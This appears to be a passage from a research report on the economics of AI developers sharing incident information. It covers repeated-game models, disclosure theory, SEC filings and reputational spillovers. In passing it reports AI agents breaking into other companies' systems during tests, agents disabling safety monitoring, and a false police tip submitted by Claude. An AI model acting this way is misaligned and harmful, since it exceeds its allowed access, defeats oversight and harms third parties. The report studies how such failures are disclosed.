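Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding the competition that Gordon and colleagues left out. In their model, two firms with competing products each decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing carries a leakage cost, because customers may find out about a firm's breaches and go elsewhere. But sharing also makes the other firm's product more secure, which increases demand for that product.

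Helping a rival in this way can be profitable because the rival, facing stronger demand, raises its price. The firm that shared can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. When one firm shares or invests more, that encourages the other to do more of both. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they gain more by avoiding a price war, and when they are larger, because the benefit applies to more sales. Firms never share everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leakage costs eventually outweigh the benefits.

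| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of sharing | Lowers the recipient's risk of a breach | Raises demand for the recipient's product |
| Rivalry between the firms | None | They compete on price |
| Effect on security spending | Each firm spends less, or no more | Each firm spends more |
| Sharing when firms are free to choose | None | Some, but never complete |

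The hopeful result is fragile because it depends on how the shared information affects the rival firm. If the information reduces demand for the rival's product, neither firm shares anything. If it lowers the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, the rival may cut its prices instead of raising them, which weakens the incentive to share. The second case seems quite relevant to AI developers, whose monitoring costs presumably grow with use. A developer that shares a cheaper way to catch misbehaving agents could help a competitor undercut its prices.

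Which model fits AI better probably depends on what a developer shares. If it shares a list of attack prompts that another firm can block, the list replaces work that firm would otherwise have done, as Gordon and colleagues assume. News of an unsuspected kind of failure gives other firms more work, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. That resembles the outcome in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, but I doubt that hopes of softer price competition did much to motivate the search, because a company that learns of a new danger will want to know whether it is exposed.

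### Sharing as a repeated game

Developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a firm that withholds a warning may stop receiving warnings from the others. Naghizadeh and Liu start with a single round in which each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that shares and loses a fixed amount if it shares itself. Withholding avoids that loss without reducing what the firm gains from others, so no firm shares, even when all would be better off if everyone did, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

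Now suppose n firms play this round repeatedly. In each period, a firm loses c by sharing, and its report is worth b to each of the others. The firms follow the rule that if one stops sharing, all stop for good. A firm that keeps sharing gains (n − 1)b − c in every period. A firm that stops gains (n − 1)b in the period it stops, because it still receives the others' reports, and nothing after that.

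How much the future matters to a firm depends on d, the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 9 today. An income of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − d). A firm therefore does at least as well by continuing to share if:

((n − 1)b − c) / (1 − d) ≥ (n − 1)b

This simplifies to:

d ≥ c / ((n − 1)b)

The value of d depends partly on patience, but even a patient firm will give the future little weight if it expects the exchange to dissolve, or expects to pull so far ahead that the others' warnings stop being useful.

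The cost is c = k + pL, where k is the handling cost, p is the chance of a leak and L is the loss from a leak. The following numbers are invented, except six, which is the number of firms in the Frontier Model Forum. The handling cost is 1 throughout.

| Situation | Value of a report b | Chance of a leak p | Loss from a leak L | Cost of sharing c | Lowest d at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
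| Before a public failure | 1 | 0.05 | 40 | 3 | 0.6 |
| After it | 1 | 0.05 | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| After it, with half the chance of a leak | 1 | 0.025 | 80 | 3 | 0.6 |
| After it, with more valuable reports | 1.67 | 0.05 | 80 | 5 | 0.6 |

Before the failure, each firm receives 5 and gives up 3 per period, for a net gain of 2. When d = 0.6, gaining 2 in every period is worth 5 in total, the same as the firm could get by stopping. A firm that gives the future more weight than this (d above 0.6) keeps sharing.

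The public failure then doubles the loss from a leak, perhaps because journalists, legislators and customers are now looking for the next case and a leaked report that might have gone unnoticed in June makes headlines in August. A firm now loses 5 and gains 5 by sharing. It would have to value the future as much as the present just to break even, so sharing fails, even though the reports are as useful as before and no more likely to leak.

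Halving the chance of a leak brings the threshold back to 0.6, which is why the confidentiality rules of a shared body matter so much. But a public failure may also make reports more valuable. After July 2026, every developer had good reason to want the details of its rivals' containment failures. If the value of a report rises by two thirds, that fully offsets the doubled loss from a leak. To tell which effect was larger, one would need to measure both the value of a report and the loss from a leak, and I don't know of any measurement of either for AI developers.

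Slow detection makes sharing harder to sustain. If a firm can withhold reports for four periods before the others notice, it gains from withholding four times before it loses anything. The condition then applies to d⁴ instead of d, which raises the threshold for d before the failure from 0.6 to about 0.88. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own break-ins, so its competitors could hardly have noticed sooner that it had not reported it.

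### What the game leaves out

The rule that all firms stop sharing if any one of them stops requires them to know who has stopped. They can't know for certain, because the exchange exists to reveal things that outsiders cannot check. A firm that reports nothing may be hiding a failure or may not have had one.

Suppose each honest firm has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly suspected in each period. With six honest firms, the chance of at least one false alarm per period is about 26 percent, and the exchange would last roughly four periods on average before a false alarm ended it. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can do much better if an independent monitor publishes an assessment of each firm, even an imperfect one. In their worked example with two firms, a bad assessment of one lowers its future payoff and raises the other's, so the exchange can continue. Without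 a monitor, the firms can achieve something similar if they can tell one another whom they suspect.

Acting alone on private suspicions works less well. *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) cites a 2002 proof by Compte that "all stop" rules cannot sustain full sharing when each firm acts only on its own suspicions, even if those suspicions are highly informative. AI developers that want an exchange to last would therefore do well to discuss with each other who is contributing, though that conversation might be awkward.

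The game also treats the firms as identical. In reality, one developer might lose 80 from a leak while the others lose 40, perhaps because that developer is about to sell shares or has built its reputation on safety. It would stop sharing, while the other five would rather continue. If they dropped the harsh rule and continued without that developer, each would receive 4 instead of 5, and the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. After a second departure the threshold would reach 1, so losing two of the six members would do as much damage as doubling the loss from a leak. One firm's exit can therefore cause others to leave.

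Contributions also vary in quality. A firm can send a report every month and still withhold everything embarrassing, or describe a failure too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. Even honest reports may overlap. In another of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, each additional sharer adds less than the one before because it repeats some of what others have already shared. If five developers find the same flaw in the same contractor's test environment, the fifth report adds much less than the first.

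A new firm has no record of sharing, so existing members must decide whether to show it everything or make it contribute first. It is also one more place from which a secret could leak. Suppose each recipient adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak, which gives the original 5 percent for six firms. Expanding to eleven firms raises what each member loses by sharing from 3 to 5, but each member now receives 10, so the threshold falls to 0.5. Adding firms helps in this example, but a single newcomer with poor security could reverse the result.

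### Who contributes in practice

The early evidence from cybersecurity is discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48 percent of respondents said they told no one, and fewer than 10 percent said they notified an ISAC. But some respondents may not have belonged to an ISAC, so the survey is better evidence that many companies kept incidents to themselves than that ISAC members were free riding.

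The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which circulates technical traces of cyberattacks among companies and agencies, provides better evidence about participants. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that membership and the volume of shared indicators had both grown, but recommended getting participants to share more themselves to improve the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2020).

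Membership then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. According to The Record, the inspector general attributed the drop in sharing largely to one important federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. The programme also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Apparently one participant had mattered more than scores of others, so the programme was very different from an exchange among six equal firms. The number of members is a poor guide to how much an exchange would lose if its main contributor left.

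The most direct evidence for AI comes from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. It names competitive incentives as one reason a developer may not share a finding.

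Many attacks that work on one model also work on others, but a researcher who wants to warn every affected company usually has to do it alone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares one report that the researcher can send to many recipients. When they released it in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. If it is widely adopted, the first company to receive a report will no longer decide who else hears about it, which will get around developers' reluctance to share, at least for flaws that outsiders find.

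The survey is weaker evidence about what developers tell each other privately. Longpre and colleagues examined reporting forms and published policies, and a confidential exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's would barely appear in either. They also found that 8 of the 12 systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, including three of the four forms that developers offered. Developers could therefore be sharing a fair amount despite the "little evidence" of it. Still, if they routinely shared outsiders' reports, they would probably tell the researchers who submit them, at least so that those researchers didn't have to contact every other developer themselves.

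Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more pessimistic. They argue that under a voluntary system, developers are unlikely to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and that some mandatory disclosure will be necessary. Their report is about insurance for AI agents, and insurers would benefit from the data. They also admit that insurers have held back their own data when they thought it gave them a pricing advantage. OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had disabled safety monitoring is a counterexample, though we can't tell from the two embarrassing cases it published how many it kept back.

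Ignorance of the benefits is probably not the main reason developers hold back from sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked ways of improving AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. People can want an exchange to exist and still hope that others will supply most of the reports.

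### Why threats from outsiders are easier to share

Developers seem more willing to tell each other about attackers than about their own mistakes. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google help each other detect customers who copy their models, but the Forum's agreement has no separate category for incidents.

The repeated game may partly explain this. A firm that reports an attack is usually the victim, so a leak does it less harm. If the loss from a leak is 10 instead of 40, what the firm loses by sharing falls to 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.3. Even if a public failure doubles the loss from a leak, the threshold rises only to 0.4. An exchange about outside threats could therefore survive a public failure that ended an exchange about the members' own errors.

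The other members can also check a report about an attacker more easily than one about a developer's own agents. If OpenAI names a suspicious account or traffic pattern, Anthropic can look for it in its own records and will soon notice if OpenAI's tips are worthless. But only OpenAI has the records of what its own agents did in its own test environment. Helping a competitor stop a shared attacker also carries less commercial risk. An imitation of Claude competes with ChatGPT too, so OpenAI has something to gain when Anthropic stops the copying. It has much less reason to want Anthropic's agents to become more reliable.

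The distinction isn't absolute. Automated Indicator Sharing covers outside threats, yet it lost more than half its participants. A report of an attack can also reveal a weakness in the victim's security. Conversely, news of the break-ins during Irregular's tests seems to have reached several developers within days, although the models involved were their own. Part of the fault lay in the unnoticed internet connection, so the contractor could warn its clients without any of them having to admit a failure to the others.

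Developers might be able to share more of their own errors in the same way, by describing the fault without describing the incident. "Check whether your test machines can reach the internet" is a useful warning even if it omits whose model got out and what it did. But a warning that short would not help another developer work out why the model kept going after it got out.

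## What outsiders conclude from a disclosure and from silence

When a developer publishes nothing about its failures, customers, investors and regulators have to guess why. Their guess determines how much the developer benefits from staying silent.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a firm gains nothing by hiding a bad record. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent, but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should expect an empty box.

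The same reasoning can apply to AI developers. Suppose each developer's safety record has a score from 0 (terrible) to 100 (spotless), with every score equally likely. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. At first nobody has published, so they assume 50, and every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining developers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

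Unraveling could explain why a firm voluntarily publishes bad news. A developer with a score of 30 would like to keep its failures private, but it would rather be known as a 30 than mistaken for a 15. Anthropic's July disclosure may be an example. Reporting three break-ins in 141,006 test runs was embarrassing, but without the disclosure, a nervous customer might have imagined something much worse in the week after the Hugging Face breach.

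*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. This second case is closer to AI, since nobody outside Anthropic could read 481 million transcripts even if the company published them all.

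### How costs stop the process

Publishing a failure has downsides for a developer, such as legal work, awkward questions from journalists, or revealing details that help a competitor. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's 1983 result that if disclosure has a fixed cost, the threshold above which firms disclose rises with that cost.

In the example with scores from 0 to 100, let t be the threshold and c the cost. The silent developers have scores between 0 and t, so outsiders value them at t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent:

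t − c = t/2

t = 2c

If publishing costs 10, developers below 20 stay silent. If it costs 30, those below 60 stay silent, and if it costs 50 or more, no developer gains by publishing.

The process stops because publishing would leave some developers worse off than staying silent. When the cost is 10, a developer with a score of 18 would be left with 8 if it published, but outsiders value it at 10 if it stays silent. The threshold rises twice as fast as the cost because a higher cost silences developers with better records than those already silent, which raises the average of the silent group and makes silence more attractive to others.

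Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure may understate the cost to developers with bad records. A company that reports a break-in may face lawsuits, whereas one that reports finding no break-in probably won't. If disclosure costs more for companies with worse records, the developers with the worst records have an extra reason to keep quiet.

### How ignorance stops it

A developer may also publish nothing because it doesn't know its own safety record. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

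For this calculation, let scores run from 0 to 1 and suppose that publishing costs nothing. Each developer has a chance q of not knowing its score. Ignorant developers are a share q of the total and have an average score of 1/2. Informed developers below the threshold t are a share (1 − q)t of the total and have an average score of t/2. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value any silent developer at the combined average:

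[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

An informed developer at the threshold is indifferent when this average equals t. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

The positive solution is:

t = √q / (1 + √q)

| Chance that a developer doesn't know its record | Informed developers stay silent below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that know their record |
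|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers are ignorant, most of the silent ones have nothing to withhold, which helps the others avoid suspicion. When only a tenth are ignorant, about two thirds of the silent developers are withholding something, so outsiders have reason to suspect them all.

### What one developer's search implies about its rivals

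Before July 2026, it was believable that a developer did not know its agents had broken into another company's systems. After Anthropic found three such cases within about a day of starting to look, it was harder to believe that a rival with similar records could not do the same. In the model, if the chance that a developer is uninformed falls from 50 to 10 percent, informed developers with scores between 0.24 and 0.41 publish records they would previously have withheld.

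In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. If the public had known at the time about Irregular's warnings to developers, people could no longer have assumed that Meta and Google hadn't looked.

Unraveling is only one possible explanation of that summer's events, and it fits some of them badly. If it were correct, the developers with the cleanest records should have been the most eager to publish, especially any that had searched for incidents and found none. Yet the four companies known to have disclosed incidents by late September all had failures to report. Perhaps no large developer had searched and found nothing, or perhaps one had, but its lawyers worried that a later discovery would make the announcement look false.

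Fear of exposure explains the timing of Meta's and Google's confirmations at least as well. Anthropic may have acted partly from conscience when it warned organisations that had noticed nothing, and partly for public relations when it compared its failures with OpenAI's. A company can have several of these motives at once. OpenAI's October reports about disabled monitoring are harder to attribute to fear of exposure, because the incidents had no outside victim.

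A public failure can also raise the cost of disclosure, which works against unraveling. Suppose the failure lowers the chance that a developer is ignorant from 50 to 10 percent but raises the cost of publishing from zero to 0.15. The disclosure threshold is then 0.42, almost the same as before. If the cost rises to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.49, and informed developers disclose less than they did before the failure, even though outsiders are more suspicious of silence.

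Developers can also avoid collecting safety data so that nobody can later demand it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites earlier theoretical work on sellers who do this with data about their products. It also cites a 2011 paper by Grubb on firms that withhold even good news, because disclosing it would make a later silence harder to explain. OpenAI has accepted something like this risk by promising regular reports on misbehaving models, since people will wonder why if the reports stop.

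### How people interpret silence in the laboratory

Jin and colleagues also tested unraveling directly. They recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play a game in anonymous pairs for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

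According to the theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders reported 4s and 5s about 95 percent of the time and withheld 56 percent of the 2s and 89 percent of the 1s. Receivers who got no feedback on their guesses took silence to mean a number between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, but the withheld numbers actually averaged between 1.7 and 1.8. A sender with a 2 therefore did slightly better by staying silent.

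Receivers erred because they underestimated how often senders reported mediocre numbers. Those without feedback thought senders had reported about 27 percent of the 2s, when the real figure was about 42 percent, so they overestimated how many silent senders had 2s. Playing both roles did not prevent this error, and people who hid low numbers as senders could still be too trusting as receivers. Raising the stakes tenfold did not noticeably reduce receivers' losses either.

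Receivers guessed more accurately when players learned the true number after every round. By the last 15 rounds of that version, their average guess after silence was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Statistics on how often senders had reported each number helped much less. Jin and colleagues showed these statistics to some players after the 45 rounds, and those players' guesses hardly changed in the next five.

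People who follow AI rarely learn what a silent developer knew, so they are usually like the receivers without feedback. The press reports about Meta and Google were an exception, but a handful of cases over one summer is much less practice than 45 rounds in about an hour. The statistics result also gives little reason to hope that an annual count of disclosures will teach the public to be suspicious.

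The experiment's results may not fully apply to AI. The players earned $26.60 on average, and an experienced regulator may be much harder to fool than a student. Receivers also knew that every silent sender had seen the number, whereas a silent AI developer may have nothing to report. That makes a developer's silence easier to excuse, and perhaps more attractive to a company with something to hide.

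### Whether confession earns credit

A developer might also publish a failure because it expects people to judge it more kindly than if a journalist found the failure first. The experiment gives a hint of this. When senders reported a 1, receivers knew the number for certain, yet their average guess was between 1.25 and 1.53, depending on the version. They also guessed slightly too high when senders reported a 2, and in both cases the high guesses cost them money.

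Some of this may be carelessness, since nobody could guess below 1 and any error on a reported 1 had to be upward. But Jin and colleagues think it more plausible that receivers wanted to compensate people who had reported bad news. Errors on reported 5s shrank with experience and feedback, while receivers guessed too high on low reports in every version.

Even so, senders with a 1 did better by staying silent. Guesses about silent senders were, on average, 0.6 to 1 point higher than guesses about senders who reported a 1. The experiment cannot show whether confessing is better than being caught, because nobody exposed a silent sender in front of an audience. To test that, researchers would have to present the same failure to different groups, disclosed by the company to some and by somebody else to others.

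*Whose Risks Count?* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk involved. Investors could be rewarding candour, but they may have allowed for the risk when they first read about it. Warning that a chatbot could give dangerous advice is also much easier than admitting that it did. The Philadelphia police's reaction to Anthropic's report of the false tip suggests that a company can get little credit for admitting a real failure.

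### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges regularly file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and these reports show how often they identify AI failures to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026 to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

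| Strongest statement in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Identified the incident itself | 4 |
| Reported only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies seem to have been more likely to identify an incident when large sums were involved. One of the four identified incidents was the failure of Zillow's algorithm for buying and selling homes, which led to charges of about $304 million. Another involved General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, and a restructuring adjustment of $478 million. By contrast, companies identified none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors in their filings. The general language was often a poor substitute for identifying an incident, since only 84 of the 278 passages matched both the technology and the harm.

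The count looks fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the unidentified incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed. The legal category is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications. Reclassifying them would still leave between five and seven incidents with any specific disclosure.

The incidents were already public, mostly through news coverage, and companies have to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so these are not 300 cases of concealment. Chincholikar and Chawla do not conclude that any company broke the law. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, which excludes private companies, a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the period.

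The result does show that when almost every company is silent about its failures, investors can learn almost nothing from one company's filings about whether it had any. A company could stand out by listing its incidents, but silence would still be so common that investors might not hold it against its competitors.

General warnings can become just as uninformative. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that 12 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72 percent did so in 2025. It also reports that companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but that this connection weakened after the commission issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

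Its own comparison of incidents and filings uses an easier test than Chincholikar and Chawla's, checking only whether the company ever mentioned the relevant type of risk. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention it before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to public information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Investors therefore hear mostly about the risks that could cost the company money, and outsiders who care about other harms have even less reason to be reassured when a filing omits them.

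### Whether anyone can check

Unraveling also depends on outsiders being able to check what a firm publishes. Grossman assumes that they can check it afterwards at no cost, as a buyer can count the oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world would not meet this condition. Milgrom acknowledges that his own model makes a stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

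Outsiders can sometimes check that an AI incident happened as described. Hugging Face, for example, had its own records of the July attack. But outsiders have no comparable way to check that there were no other incidents. Even Anthropic couldn't establish this in July, because its first search missed the January break-in.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public cannot know what developers leave out. In their view, if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed the facts or required disclosure. That claim is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and was close to identifying its source, but it is much more convincing for Anthropic. They also point out that outsiders can't distinguish a developer with excellent safety practices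 from a mediocre one, which removes much of the reward for a good record.

Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to evaluate developers' safety frameworks. By their description, these organisations would judge whether a framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A verifier could do this well without ever searching a company's old transcripts or checking whether it had disclosed every incident.

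Voluntary outside review can already provide part of the check. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while gathering material for METR. A company that expects a review has good reason to recheck its own records first. However, if the company chooses which files to hand over, the reviewer can confirm what they contain but not whether anything is missing.

Letting the reviewer choose transcripts at random would not help much, because serious failures are rare. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins had appeared in just one of the 141,006 runs, a reviewer would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. It would be more practical to test the company's search tools on transcripts that contain known break-ins and see how many they miss. Outsiders could then estimate roughly how much confidence to place in a search that finds nothing.

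Grossman also suggests that when buyers can't verify quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to compensate the victim of any break-in that somebody else discovers before the developer has disclosed it. The promise would cost little if the developer's searches were thorough, but also if victims rarely noticed break-ins.

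## How one developer's failure damages the reputation of the others

When outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they may judge the whole group by its latest failure. A hospital that reads about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might put off buying any AI agent, including Anthropic's. This is a reputational spillover, in which one firm's conduct changes another firm's standing. But the hospital might instead switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, in which case the breach helps Anthropic. Which effect is stronger matters for voluntary sharing, because a developer has more reason to warn its competitors if their failures also hurt its own business.

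### Why outsiders judge firms together

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes firms in an industry as sharing a reputation as fishermen share a fishery. Firms that sell similar products tend to make them in similar ways, so news about one is some evidence about the rest, and judging them together can be reasonable. For example, anyone who concluded from Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Google had probably had break-ins too would have been right.

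A firm can also suffer even when nobody's opinion of it has changed. The US government could not determine which chemical companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Protesters singled out Nike and Starbucks over conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at rivals' suppliers were no better and any firm in those industries could have been the target.

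The damage to other developers may be greater when people don't understand the technology. Barnett and King cite Slovic and Weber's work on why a train wreck that kills many people can cause little wider alarm, while a small accident at a nuclear waste site can cause a great deal. People know how trains go wrong, but they may take the nuclear accident as a sign of worse to come. Failures of AI agents seem more like the nuclear accident. The false murder tip that Claude submitted in Philadelphia did no known harm, yet it was part of the Anthropic report that prompted a White House reporting mandate.

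### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

The best measurements of spillovers come from the American chemical industry. On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called it "an industry issue", and other companies seem to have agreed. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

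Barnett and King searched news reports for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They kept 92 that injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they examined the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, and compared each price's change over five days with the change predicted from the overall market. A lower price than predicted suggests that investors expected the accident to cost those firms sales or bring them stricter regulation.

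| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal, 1980–84 | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, 1985–89 | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began, 1990–2000 | Negligible |

Over the two decades, the firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average. So in the late 1980s, an accident elsewhere in the industry could cost a firm roughly the same share as one of its own. A communications director at Monsanto complained at the time that even a minor spill had become front-page news.

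The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4 percent of the observations come from that period. The study's more than 30,000 pairs of accidents and firms also come from only 92 accidents, and chemical shares tend to rise and fall together, so the pairs are not independent. Investors might also have calmed down by the 1990s without Responsible Care. Barnett and King checked for this by adding the time since Bhopal to their analysis, and it had no significant effect.

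Repeating the study for the summer of 2026 would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in July, and Google and Meta have such large advertising businesses that changes in their share prices would be a poor measure of trust in their models.

### Toys that nobody had recalled

Toy sales show more directly what customers do. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced far more recalls of toys and other children's products than in previous years, mostly because of lead, and almost all the recalled toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that manufacturers that had recalled nothing also suffered large losses of sales.

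In a 2009 working paper on the same episode, Freedman and colleagues estimated those losses at about 25 percent of Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys, compared with 2005. A manufacturer's sales of a type of toy it had recalled were about 30 percent lower. Shops had already removed the dangerous toys, and manufacturers had stopped selling most of them before the recall, so the lost sales reflect parents' conclusions about the toys still on the shelves.

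The 25 percent figure may partly reflect other causes, since toy fashions change every Christmas and there is no perfect comparison. A general economic slump is an unlikely explanation, because book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43 percent between 2006 and 2007. Some families may have bought video games instead of toys, but presumably not instead of baby toys.

A recall of one type of toy did not reduce a manufacturer's sales of its other types, and manufacturers with recalls even sold more in their unaffected categories than manufacturers with none. Parents may not have known which company made which toys. For example, some might have avoided Mattel without realising that it also made Fisher-Price toys. Large manufacturers may also have spent money repairing their reputations, which a small firm with a clean record could not afford to do.

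If AI customers behave like those parents, news of a break-in could make them wary of every company's agents while they keep using the chatbot of the developer involved. But people may distinguish less sharply between an AI's tasks than between kinds of toy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When someone's estimate of its accuracy after one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. A developer's failure in one area might therefore damage trust in its other services as well as in its competitors.

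### When rivals gain

A failure can also help competitors. Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen (2006) note that customers may switch to competing products during a recall, and that competitors often advertise more after such a crisis.

Whether a scandal spreads depends partly on how similar the firms are. Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments on this in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* According to Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) in *Algorithmic Transference*, the experiments showed that a scandal spreads if the company is typical of its category, or if the scandal concerns something typical of the category. A scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat, for instance, can lower people's opinion of Wendy's. The Hugging Face breach probably met both conditions. Many people see OpenAI as a typical AI company, and every developer's agents have to stay within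 the limits their operators set. If a billing error had led OpenAI to overcharge its customers, they would have had less reason to suspect Anthropic of the same thing.

A little-known company's failure can also hurt its competitors. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which people read about invented outbreaks of food poisoning at real restaurant chains. An outbreak at a leading chain made them reluctant to visit its direct competitors but had little effect on less well-known ones. An outbreak at a less well-known chain hurt both kinds of competitors, and even Outback Steakhouse, which isn't a fast-food restaurant. Perhaps people who know little about a company take its failure as evidence about the whole category. If so, the largest AI developers have reason to worry about small developers that most of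 their customers have never heard of.

Trying to repair the damage can make it worse. *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (Ames, 2017) describes research on car recalls in which a significant share of the negative talk about one brand spread to others. According to ScienceBlog, a 1 percent rise in concerns about a rival brand reduced monthly sales by $3.8 million. Advertisements apologising for a recall also increased concerns about both the recalled brand and its rivals, apparently by drawing more attention to the problem.

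A denial by a competitor could plausibly backfire for the same reason. If customers already suspect Google's agents of breaking into other companies, Google loses little by addressing the suspicion. But if they think of the breach as OpenAI's problem, a statement that Gemini would never do this may lead them to consider for the first time that it could.

### From one AI to the others

People seem to generalise more readily from one AI to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care allowance had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and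 the second group rated a person doing that job. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The difference was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology, and scores on a test of knowledge about AI made no difference. Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In a further study, they told some participants that the systems in question had little in common:

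| Who made the original mistakes | No information about variety | Described as varied |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 5.28 | 4.64 |
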